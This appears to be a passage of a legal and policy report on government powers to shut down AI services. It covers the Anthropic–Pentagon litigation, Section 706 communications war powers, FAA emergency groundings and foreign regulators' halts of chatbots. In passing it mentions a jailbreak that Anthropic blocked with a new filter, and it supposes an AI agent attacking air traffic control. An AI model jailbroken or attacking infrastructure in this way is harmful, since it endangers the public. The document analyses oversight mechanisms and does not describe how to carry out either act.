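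On September 25, however, the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the statute or the Constitution. The court found "ample support" for his decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

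The rulings can partly coexist because they concern different orders. The Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems under section 4713, while Lin ruled against the section 3252 designation and the boycott of Anthropic by all military contractors. But the judges disagreed about how much to trust the government's reasons. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary because Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

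On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Has a court ever blocked a DPA order?

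No court seems to have blocked a priority or allocation order under the Act, at least through the pandemic. Truman lost the 1952 steel seizure case, but partly because he had bypassed the Act. In the two Anthropic cases, Hegseth never issued a DPA order.

Most court cases about the Act have been disputes about money. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put military orders first during the Vietnam War. The appeals court held that the Act could excuse the delays, even where officials had asked for priority informally. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse companies for settling veterans' lawsuits over Agent Orange, a herbicide the government had compelled them to make.

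The pandemic produced little law on how far the power goes. Trump ordered his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, but the company was already preparing to build them and did not sue. His April 2020 order on meat-processing plants reached the courts only indirectly, when families of workers who died of Covid-19 sued Tyson Foods. Tyson argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had kept its plants open under federal direction. Two appeals courts disagreed, in 2021 and 2022, because the government had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never compelled it to.

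The claim appears to be true, but it is weak evidence that a shutdown order would survive a legal challenge. Companies rarely fight priority orders, because the government pays for what it takes and the customers who have to wait can't sue them for obeying. A developer that lost its main product would have much more reason to go to court. Rozenshtein expects a company facing a DPA order to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days.

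## Section 706 of the Communications Act: closing communications in war or emergency

Officials who couldn't lawfully take a developer's chips might instead try to cut its connections, so that users couldn't reach its hosted models. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control without having to show a foreign owner or a shortage. In a war, he could probably use it to disconnect a data center. Short of war or a threat of war, the section gives him power over radio but not over wires, including the cables that data centers mostly use to reach the internet.

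### Radio in any emergency, wires only in war

Section 706 appears in the U.S. Code as 47 U.S.C. 606, under the heading "War powers of President". Subsection (c) covers radio and subsection (d) covers wire communications. To act under either, the president must consider it necessary for national security or defense.

| | Radio, subsection (c) | Wires, subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proclamation of war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency", or a need to preserve American neutrality | A proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States" |
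| What the president can close | Any radio station, and certain transmitting devices that could serve as navigational aids | Any "facility or station for wire communication" |
| What else he can do | Remove equipment, suspend communications regulations, or let a government department use or control the station | The same |
| Time limit | None | Six months after the war or threat ends |

The government owes owners just compensation when a department uses or controls their equipment. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low gets 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The payment clause covers "use or control" and doesn't mention closing, so a company that the president ordered off the network might have to rely on the Constitution's protection of private property. Carriers that give priority to defense messages in wartime have legal immunity, but the section has no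 similar clause for carriers that shut down.

A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000. An individual faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for disobeying in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Congress also reserved the right to end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. After *Chadha*, that clause is almost certainly unconstitutional, and Congress never amended it to fix the problem, as it did with the National Emergencies Act. To end a wartime closure against the president's wishes, Congress would therefore have to pass a law over his veto.

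### From Wilson's telephones to Pearl Harbor

The radio power is older than the Communications Act. The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close stations in war, public peril or disaster, according to notes on govinfo. The law professor David Opderbeck writes in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (2013) that Woodrow Wilson used the 1912 act in the First World War to put all the country's radio stations under the Navy.

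Wilson needed a new law to take over telephone and telegraph lines. Congress passed one on July 16, 1918, and Wilson issued his proclamation six days later. At midnight on July 31, his postmaster general, Albert Burleson, took control of every telephone and telegraph system in the country. Wilson wanted the lines working, so the companies' managers kept running them. The companies signed contracts under which they received fixed payments and the government kept the revenue.

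Burleson then set new telephone rates. In January 1919, two months after the fighting stopped, South Dakota sued to keep its own lower rates. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the state in *Dakota Central Telephone Company et al. v. State of South Dakota* (1919). Chief Justice Edward White held that Congress could give the president this power in wartime and that complete control of the lines included setting prices. The state's side had also argued that nothing justified the takeover and attacked the motives behind it. White answered that this was at most a complaint about abuse of discretion, which was "beyond the reach of judicial power". Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without giving reasons.

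That line is weaker support for a Section 706 order than it seems, though any government lawyer defending one would quote it. Congress had passed the 1918 law for a war the country was already fighting, and the companies had accepted the takeover by contract. The dispute was over telephone bills, and the takeover hadn't cut off anyone's service.

The 1918 law lapsed after the war, and the Communications Act at first gave the president emergency control only over radio. A Department of Justice opinion from before the wire power existed advised that he could take over the country's radio stations or, if he didn't want to go that far, control them enough to stop particular messages from leaving the country. On December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor, Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations, which Harry Truman revoked in 1947. (A telecommunications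 lawyer writes in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that no president has ever invoked the war powers in the 1934 Act. Roosevelt's order shows that this is wrong.)

Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended extending the president's emergency power to cover wire communications. Its report, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), explained that the military might need to close or use a line "without any delay whatsoever" and couldn't stop to negotiate with several thousand telephone companies. The report added that no agency planned a general takeover of the networks. Congress enacted the extension in January 1942.

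### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

On June 10, 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced S. 3480, a cybersecurity bill. It would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical infrastructure to take protective measures if hackers were attacking that infrastructure or were about to. The bill covered only systems whose failure would cause a catastrophe, which the Department of Homeland Security defined by criteria such as more than 2,500 deaths or more than $25 billion in first-year losses. The president would have had to choose the least disruptive measure that would work. His orders would have expired after 30 days unless he extended them, and he would have needed Congress's approval to extend them past 120 days.

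Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch. The Internet Governance Project's *"Kill switch" bill ramifications for the DNS root zone* (2010) reported that civil liberties and industry groups thought it would let the president order companies to disconnect parts of the internet. Free Press (2011), a media advocacy group, complained that the bill defined emergencies vaguely and lacked effective checks.

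The bill's sponsors replied that the president already had a broader power to shut down communications. *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, described Section 706 as "nearly unchecked authority" and presented the bill as a way to make a president less likely to use that authority.

The administration was much less sure of its legal position. At a June 15 hearing, transcribed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-1103*, Collins asked Philip Reitinger of the Department of Homeland Security whether any legal research or court decision showed that officials could use Section 706 against an attack that fell short of a threat of war. He didn't name any. He called the section "hoary", said that the president had other powers as well, and conceded that many of the legal questions were still unanswered.

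In its report that December, the committee accepted that the president could take over wire communications and shut a network down (U.S. Senate (2010)). The committee was unsure whether he could order anything narrower, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or give orders to a company outside the communications business, such as a power plant. Both doubts apply to AI, because a developer is also outside the communications business and officials would normally want to block one model without shutting down the network.

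The bill never became law, and Opderbeck notes that later versions dropped the express emergency power. The bill's opponents defeated a power that had time limits and required the least disruptive means, but the 1942 power, which has no 30-day limit and no such requirement, stayed in force.

### A secret procedure for mobile networks

The government has also prepared to shut down mobile networks with the carriers' cooperation. Standard Operating Procedure 303 dates from March 9, 2006, according to VICE's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*. It sets out how to switch off wireless service in a crisis, for instance to stop somebody from setting off a bomb by phone, and how to restore it afterwards. The Benton Institute's *Court won’t force US to divulge secret strategy* reported that an appeals court called it a "unified voluntary process".

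In 2011 officials in the San Francisco Bay Area cut mobile service in the subway system to quell a protest. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, then asked the Department of Homeland Security for the national procedure for such shutdowns and sued when the department refused. Judge James Boasberg ruled for EPIC in November 2013, but the federal appeals court in Washington reversed him on February 10, 2015. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the appeals court reasoned that releasing the procedure could endanger anyone near an unexploded bomb, because criminals could learn how to get around a shutdown or impersonate the officials who verify one. The court allowed Homeland Security to withhold most, and perhaps all, of the procedure. EPIC unsuccessfully asked the Supreme Court to review the decision that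 August.

The judges decided only who could read the procedure, so the case is not a precedent on whether a shutdown would be lawful. It shows that officials can plan a shutdown with a few companies years in advance and keep the terms secret. They could make a similar arrangement with cloud providers and AI developers. That would be quicker than an order, and the government would not have to prove its authority. EPIC's objection that secret shutdown rules threaten public safety and First Amendment freedoms would apply to that arrangement too.

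### Attempts to repeal it

Congress last changed the substance of Section 706 in 1951. The U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, checked in April 2026, shows the section still in force despite several bills to repeal or narrow it.

In September 2020, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced the *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*, which would have repealed both the radio and the wire powers. It died in committee. Paul tried again in 2024 with the REPUBLIC Act, a broader bill on emergency powers that his office says would end the president's ability to seize communications infrastructure. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) includes a version of the REPUBLIC Act with a section on these powers, so the idea has supporters in both parties.

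Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, preferred to keep the power but restrict it. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a document from her office, describes a bill that would let a president act only against an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. The president would have 12 hours to notify congressional leaders. The order would normally lapse 48 hours after that unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party. The Senate can seldom move that fast on a contested measure, so most shutdowns would end within three days unless both parties saw the danger. The bill would also compensate both customers and providers.

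### Is a data center a facility for wire communication?

The wire power covers a data center only if the center is a "facility or station for wire communication". The FCC's *Communications Act of 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable "between the points of origin and reception", including all the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental to such transmission".

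The government could reasonably argue that those words cover a data center, which receives prompts and sends answers over cables and contains routers and switches that only carry such traffic. The fact that its owner isn't a telephone company would not by itself exempt it. The House committee wanted the wire power partly because companies "engaged in other businesses" owned thousands of miles of wire.

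But most of a data center looks more like a customer of the network than a part of it. A prompt's transmission ends at the server, the model works out an answer, and a new transmission carries the answer back. People send the prompt to get that computing done, so it is hardly incidental to the transmission. If sending and receiving messages were enough to bring a facility under section 706, the president could close any bank, newspaper or home with a broadband connection, and Congress is unlikely to have meant that in 1942.

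The cables and routers that link a data center to the outside world are probably wire facilities, but the racks of chips probably are not, and a court could reasonably treat them separately. An order that closed only the links would leave the model running but unreachable, which for a hosted service has nearly the same effect as switching it off. It would also disconnect every other company that rented space there, and officials would have to repeat it at each data center that hosted the model.

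The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications companies, claimed broad authority over the internet to stop providers from favoring some websites over others. Opderbeck thinks this may also have enlarged the president's emergency powers. That matters most for the president's power to suspend the FCC's rules. The power to close a facility doesn't obviously depend on whether the FCC regulates it.

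Laura West, who has written about executive power during a cyberattack, thinks most scholars were "hasty" in concluding that Section 706 lets a president shut down the internet at all. She considers existing law "wholly inadequate" for isolating dangerous computers or parts of a network and wants Congress to write a new law.

### Orders to network operators

Internet providers run facilities for wire communication, so in a war the president could try to cut off access to the model through them. Eshoo's office believes he could make them shut down indefinitely. A provider's customers would then lose email, banking and perhaps emergency calls as well as the chatbot.

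Officials would much rather tell providers to drop one model's traffic and carry the rest. This probably doesn't count as "closing" a facility, but the clause on use or control may permit it. In its old radio opinion, the Justice Department read the same words as allowing control over individual messages, and the House committee said that the wire power would be the same in substance as the radio power. On that theory, a government department could take control of a provider's routers only as much as needed to block a list of addresses, and the government would have to pay the provider.

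Even a narrow block would disrupt unrelated services, because many developers offer their models through large cloud platforms, where the same address may serve both a model and a hospital's records or a shop's website. Products built on the blocked model would also fail, including some whose users did not know the products depended on it. Officials would find it hard to block every network path, and a block would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

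The radio power does not require a threat of war. The president can close radio stations in any national emergency, and the JURIST commentary reads this as covering all the country's licensed mobile networks. Closing them would cut off phones that weren't on Wi-Fi from the chatbot and everything else, but anyone with a cable connection could still use the chatbot. The president can also close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, and a lawyer might argue that this includes servers. However, the power covers only devices that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away, because Congress was worried in 1951 about an enemy navigating by American signals.

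### The threat of war and the First Amendment

Congress never defined "war" or "threat of war" in the Act, and *Dakota Central* suggests that judges would hesitate to question a president who proclaimed either. If Chinese military hackers were using an AI model against the power grid, a president could plausibly issue such a proclamation, but might be reluctant to because it could make the confrontation worse.

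The wire clause would be harder to apply to an American model that malfunctioned with no foreign government involved, because Congress listed disasters and other national emergencies in the radio clause but not in the wire clause. A judge could therefore accept everything the president said about the danger and still find that it was not a threat of war. The government would reply that the statute requires only the president's proclamation. *Dakota Central* would support that argument, but accepting it would make Congress's distinction between radio and wires almost meaningless.

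Users would also object under the First Amendment, as WeChat's users did in 2020. Closing a network would silence far more people than the WeChat ban would have, most of whom would have nothing to do with the model. An order limited to one model's traffic would be easier to defend, but it has less clear support in Section 706 than closing the whole network does.

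## Aviation emergency orders: how a standing regulator grounds a fleet in days

Closing a network to stop one AI model would be crude, and officials have hardly any experience of doing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has plenty of experience withdrawing a single product, and can ground every American aircraft of one type within hours, without a war, a foreign threat or a presidential declaration. It has sometimes done so before anyone knew why an aircraft had crashed. The FAA is a reasonable model for people who want a quick way to shut down AI systems, but it is fast mostly because of work that it and the airlines do before an accident, and little of that work has an equivalent in AI.

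### Certificates, directives and emergency orders

An airline can't fly a new kind of airliner until the FAA has approved the design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, and the airline needs a certificate to operate. The FAA can therefore ground an airliner by suspending one of these certificates.

When the FAA finds a defect that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it usually issues an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires owners to make specific inspections or repairs. Ordinarily it publishes a proposal, considers public comments and then writes the final rule. This process can take months. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip the comments for "good cause", which means that seeking them would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

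When a danger is too urgent to wait for public comment, the FAA can send an emergency airworthiness directive to every American owner and operator it knows of. The directive binds each of them on receipt. The agency later publishes it, which makes it binding on everyone else, and invites comments. The justification can be very short. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), which grounded the MD-11 cargo jet, explains in one paragraph that the danger was too severe to wait for comments.

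The FAA has a broader power under 49 U.S.C. 46105(c). The administrator may issue orders immediately, "with or without notice", when he "is of the opinion" that an emergency related to safety in air commerce requires it (FindLaw, *49 U.S.C. § 46105*). He can ignore the usual procedures, but he must begin a proceeding about the emergency at once.

Airlines and pilots have strong reasons to obey. When the FAA used this power in 2019, pilots who broke the order risked a fine of up to $1,466 per flight or losing their licence. An airline risked losing its operating certificate, which it needs to stay in business.

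Under section 46110, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations and Proceedings* (1997), anyone with a substantial interest in an order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The court can suspend the order during its review if there is good cause. It must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

Four groundings show how quickly officials have used these powers:

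| Aircraft | What happened | Days until the FAA grounded the fleet | US aircraft grounded | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Crash, May 25, 1979 | 4 (briefly, for inspections), then 12 (the lasting order) | 138 | FAA lifted the lasting order on July 13, 1979 |
| 737 MAX | Second crash, March 10, 2019 | 3 | 72 | FAA lifted the order on November 18, 2020 |
| 737-9 | Panel blew out in flight, January 5, 2024 | 1 | About 171 | FAA approved inspections on January 24, 2024 |
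| MD-11 | Crash, November 4, 2025 | 4 | 109 | FedEx resumed flights in May 2026 |

### The DC-10: two groundings of the fleet and a judge's order

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing while taking off from Chicago. The plane crashed, killing all 271 people on board. Judge Robb (1981) describes the next two weeks in detail in *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*.

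The FAA first told airlines to inspect the pylons. The airlines found cracks, so on May 29 the agency grounded the U.S. DC-10 fleet until the airlines had inspected it more thoroughly. The jets were soon flying again. By June 2, accident investigators had found a likely cause. Some mechanics had saved time by removing the engine and pylon together with a forklift, against the manufacturer's advice, and reinstalling them that way could crack the mounting. FAA administrator Langhorne Bond then grounded only the aircraft that mechanics had handled with a forklift, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

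The Airline Passengers Association, a company that sold flight insurance and memberships to travellers, went to federal court in Washington to get all DC-10s grounded. One judge deferred to the FAA. On June 5 another judge, Aubrey Robinson, ordered the agency to ground the whole US DC-10 fleet, reasoning that passengers could suffer irreparable harm, whereas "all the airlines lose is money".

The FAA's lawyers asked for a chance to defend its decision, and Robinson postponed his order until a hearing the next day. The FAA had begun drafting a directive to ground the planes but stopped, according to The Michigan Daily's *DC-10 groundings negated pending hearing* (1979).

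That evening the agency confirmed cracks in two more American Airlines jets. Earlier inspections had missed the cracks, and officials at first believed that forklifts had not caused them. If so, grounding only the aircraft serviced with forklifts was not enough. At 2:20 a.m. on June 6, Bond decided to suspend the type certificate. An FAA official handed the order to the manufacturer's president in his Los Angeles office at 3:48 a.m.

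The FAA later concluded that bad maintenance had caused those two cracks, so Bond had grounded the fleet partly on a mistaken reading of the evidence. The decision was still sensible, because he had just learned that his inspections could miss cracks and he could not yet be sure how they had formed.

### The 737 MAX: the last country to act

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, Europe's regulator did so on March 12, and Canada followed early on March 13, according to FlightGlobal. Britain and Australia also acted before the United States. Fortune (2019) called this a break with convention, since other countries had relied on the FAA's judgment for decades. Boeing's chief executive defended the aircraft in a call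 with Donald Trump.

The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the evidence to ground the jet. On March 11 it told foreign regulators to expect mandatory design changes by April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Shake Confidence in International Air Safety*. Trump announced the grounding two days later. The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), used the emergency power in section 46105(c). It relied on new evidence from the wreckage about how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured after takeoff, and on improved satellite tracking of its flight path. Both pointed to similarities with the Lion Air crash. By then Boeing was also recommending a suspension.

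Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* reports the findings of the Transportation Department's inspector general. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had recommended grounding the plane sooner because the two crashes looked alike to them. One drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, but nobody finished it and managers did not review it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data. Other evidence suggested that the crashes were unrelated. The inspector general found that waiting for data was normal for the FAA but called its processes outdated.

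No American MAX crashed during those three days, so the delay did no direct harm. But it risked passengers' lives, and other regulators had refused to take that risk on much the same public evidence. The FAA ultimately grounded the jet without the best data, before specialists were due to begin analysing the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders.

The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), airlines had to make the corrections in a new airworthiness directive, retrain pilots and carry out maintenance before they could fly the aircraft again.

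### The 737-9 and the MD-11: acting without a known cause

The FAA moved faster in the next two cases. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. The airline began its own checks and cleared 18 of its 65 aircraft the next day, according to its statement on Flightradar24 (2024). The same day, after this single incident, the FAA sent all owners an emergency directive that banned further flights until they had inspected the aircraft and made any repairs.

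Boeing wrote inspection instructions, but the FAA would not approve them until it had seen data from the first 40 inspections. On January 24 it approved a process that included checks of particular bolts, guide tracks and fittings. Alaska hoped to fly a few of the jets on January 26, and United planned to resume on January 28, according to Australian Aviation's *FAA lifts MAX 9 ban but puts Boeing on notice* (2024).

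The MD-11 is a descendant of the DC-10, and its grounding followed a similar accident. On November 4, 2025, a UPS MD-11 cargo jet lost its left engine and pylon while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. UPS and FedEx grounded their MD-11s before the government did (Duster, 2025, *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*). Boeing had recommended the grounding (Broderick, 2025, *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*).

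The FAA followed with an emergency directive on November 8, while investigators were still looking for the cause. The agency reasoned that other aircraft of the same design were likely to have the same problem. Six days later, it extended the ban to the remaining DC-10s and the related MD-10s because their engine mounts were similar. That brought the total to 167 American aircraft.

Investigators found fatigue cracking in a part that connected the engine to the wing. In April 2026, Congressman McGarvey (2026) urged the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. The agency instead approved Boeing's procedure, which requires airlines to replace a structural component (FreightWaves, *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*). FedEx resumed commercial flights on May 10. The grounding could cost FedEx up to $175 million (AVweb, *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*). UPS had already retired its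 MD-11s.

The failures in these two cases were easier to identify than those in the 737 MAX crashes. Anyone could see that a panel or an engine had come off, whereas investigators had to infer what had happened to the MAX from tracking data and wreckage. Misbehavior by an AI model would often have to be inferred too.

### How courts have treated emergency orders

Courts have allowed the FAA to act first and hold a hearing later. In January 1974 an aircraft belonging to Air East, a small airline, crashed at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, killing 12 people. The FAA used an emergency power to revoke the company's certificate without notice or a prior hearing. *Certificates-Emergency Revocation*, a case note, reports that a federal appeals court rejected the company's challenge in *Air East v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1975), holding that the statute granting this power was not too vague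 and did not deny the company due process. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

The airlines had more success in *British Caledonian*, where they argued about law instead of safety. On the day Bond suspended the DC-10's certificate, he also banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace. European regulators agreed on a strict inspection program and let their own DC-10s fly again from June 19, but the United States kept its ban until July 13, and several foreign airlines sued.

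In 1981 the appeals court in Washington ruled for them. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates unless the issuing country has fallen below the treaty's minimum standards. The FAA had never claimed that any European country had fallen below them. Congress had told the agency to respect treaties, and the court would not let it use its general safety powers to avoid that instruction.

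Judge Robb stressed that the court did not need to examine any technical evidence. Judges generally let the FAA decide whether an aircraft is dangerous, both because the statute depends on the administrator's opinion and because they have little basis for second-guessing engineers. Robinson's 1979 order was an exception, but he wanted the FAA to be more cautious. Judges are much less deferential about which aircraft Congress allowed the agency to control.

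The decision also helps people who challenge short emergency orders. The government argued that the case was moot because the ban had ended after five weeks. The court disagreed, because the ban was too short to be fully litigated before it ended and the airlines could reasonably expect another ban. Legion LegalTech could have made the same argument about the June 2026 order if it had shown that it was likely to face another order.

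But the foreign airlines won about two years after the ban had ended, too late to restore the flights they had lost. A challenge to the domestic grounding brought a quicker ruling. In July 1979 Judge William Fowler, who heard cases for the National Transportation Safety Board, sided with an airline and ruled that the grounding should end in 48 hours unless the FAA successfully appealed to the full board, according to the newspaper report *Blow to DC10 hopes*. The FAA planned to appeal, and it lifted the grounding itself that month.

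### What makes grounding fast, and what AI lacks

The FAA's most important advantage is that it can take away a licence that airlines need to fly. A developer needs no federal licence to release an AI model in the United States, and the government's review of advanced models before release is voluntary. In June, the Commerce Department had to treat the use of a chatbot as an export, partly because it had no approval of the model to suspend.

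The FAA also knows whom to contact, because owners have to register their aircraft. A hosted AI model is simpler in this respect, since one letter to Anthropic reached every user in June, while the FAA had to deal with eight American airlines in 1979. The government has no list of operators for open-weight models.

Aviation and AI also differ in what information reaches officials. Airliners carry flight recorders, operators must report accidents, and an independent federal board investigates them. AI developers keep the logs of what their models do, and no general federal law requires them to report an incident. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those reports could give officials early warning, but the office can't take a model offline.

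Even with good data, a regulator needs people who can interpret it. In 1979 more than 100 FAA investigators worked with McDonnell Douglas, the DC-10's manufacturer, to find the problem. The federal office that tests AI models has only about 30 staff. An AI regulator could rely on the developer's engineers, as the FAA did when Boeing wrote the inspection instructions for the 737-9, but it would need enough experts of its own to check their work.

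The FAA can also ground an aircraft without deciding whether to ground it permanently. Under the MD-11 directive, each jet could fly again once its owner had inspected and repaired it using a method that a named FAA manager had approved. No approved method existed when the FAA issued the directive, and finding one took six months, but the airlines knew what kind of proof they needed and who would judge it. Anthropic had no such procedure to follow in June and had to negotiate.

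Congress could copy much of this for AI by requiring licences and incident reports, hiring engineers and setting out how a suspended model returns to service. Repairs would be harder to copy. A mechanic can replace a cracked part and measure the new one, but blocking one jailbreak, as Anthropic's new filter did, does not show how many others remain. An AI regulator might therefore find it easy to order a model offline but very hard to decide when it is safe to bring back.

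In one way, though, the case for acting on a single incident is stronger for AI. The FAA has to infer that a defect found in one aircraft exists in others of the same type, which differ in age and maintenance history. Unmodified copies of a model have identical weights, so a dangerous behavior in one is very likely possible in the rest, at least if they run with similar tools and safeguards.

A mistaken shutdown may also be more disruptive for AI than for aviation. The three U.S. airlines that flew the 737 MAX had 72 of them, about 3% of their combined fleets, so they could mostly use other jets. Many companies build products around one AI model and might not be able to replace it overnight.

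### What the FAA could order about AI

The FAA can ground an aircraft because of its software. Investigators suspected that a program on the 737 MAX had pushed the Lion Air jet's nose down after receiving bad sensor data, and Boeing was already working on a fix when the FAA grounded the plane. If an AI system that helped airliners land proved dangerous, the FAA could ground every aircraft that carried it, as it can for a mechanical defect.

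The order would not affect the same AI system anywhere else. Suppose a developer sold one model to airlines for cockpit use and to hospitals. The FAA could stop aircraft from flying with it, but the hospitals could keep using it and the developer could keep selling it to them. Other regulators have halted AI services under their own laws, but the FAA's emergency power covers only safety in air commerce.

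If an AI agent attacked air traffic control, the FAA could certainly stop flights. A government lawyer might argue that it could also order the developer to switch the agent off, because the statute allows orders "to meet the emergency" and doesn't list who must obey them. This argument would probably fail. The court in *British Caledonian* refused to let the FAA use general safety language to ground foreign aircraft. A judge would have even more reason to reject an order to a company that makes software rather than aircraft and had never needed the FAA's permission to operate.

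## Regulators that have already halted AI services

Outside aviation, several regulators have halted AI services under existing laws. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) halted a robotaxi company's service, Italy's privacy regulator halted two chatbots, and Indonesia and Malaysia halted a third. The regulators acted within days or weeks, and most of the companies yielded. But each order relied on road-safety, privacy or content law and covered only one product in one territory.

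| Product and place | Legal basis | When the regulator acted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California | State rules on driverless vehicles | 22 days after a crash | Cruise's owner gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | EU privacy law | 10 days after a data breach | OpenAI met the regulator's conditions within a month |
| DeepSeek, Italy | EU privacy law | 2 days after an inquiry | Still in force in March 2026 |
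| Grok, Indonesia | Rules for online services | January 10, 2026 | Indonesia began restoring access on February 1, with conditions |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications law | 8 days after a first formal notice | Malaysia lifted the block after 12 days |

### Cruise's driverless permits

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk, and she fell in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

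Cruise met state officials the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company didn't mention that the car had moved again. The department found out from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit with immediate effect, because the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information.

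Cruise had five days to request a hearing, which the department would have had to hold within 21 days, but a request would not have paused the suspension. The company said it would pause its driverless cars in San Francisco, InsideEVs reported, and it doesn't appear to have gone to court. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board. The statement set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the faults to get its permits back.

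The department could act this way because Cruise, like an airline, needed a permit to operate. But it took half of the 22 days to get the complete video from Cruise. An AI regulator that depends on a developer's logs could lose time in the same way. California's rules at least made the misrepresentation a ground for suspension in itself, so the department didn't have to settle every technical question about the car first.

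### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante used Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a regulator limit or ban such processing. Its president issued the order alone because the matter was urgent, and the full board ratified it on April 8, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

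The order covered data processing, but ChatGPT could hardly serve people in Italy without processing what they typed. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI blocked users there and told the Italian authority, the Garante, that it wanted to cooperate. OpenAI and the Garante met by video on April 5. On April 11 the Garante made nine demands, seven of them due by April 30, and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met those seven. OpenAI had to publish a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer a way to correct or delete false information about them, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28.

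The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. This claim is probably right about the timing, since OpenAI made the changes within weeks of losing access to a national market.

OpenAI seems never to have challenged the ban, but it did challenge the €15 million fine that came out of the same investigation in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the judge didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in a European country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no recognized base in March 2023, so any national regulator could act against it. Ireland's regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish company in February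 2024, and the case should have moved to Dublin then.

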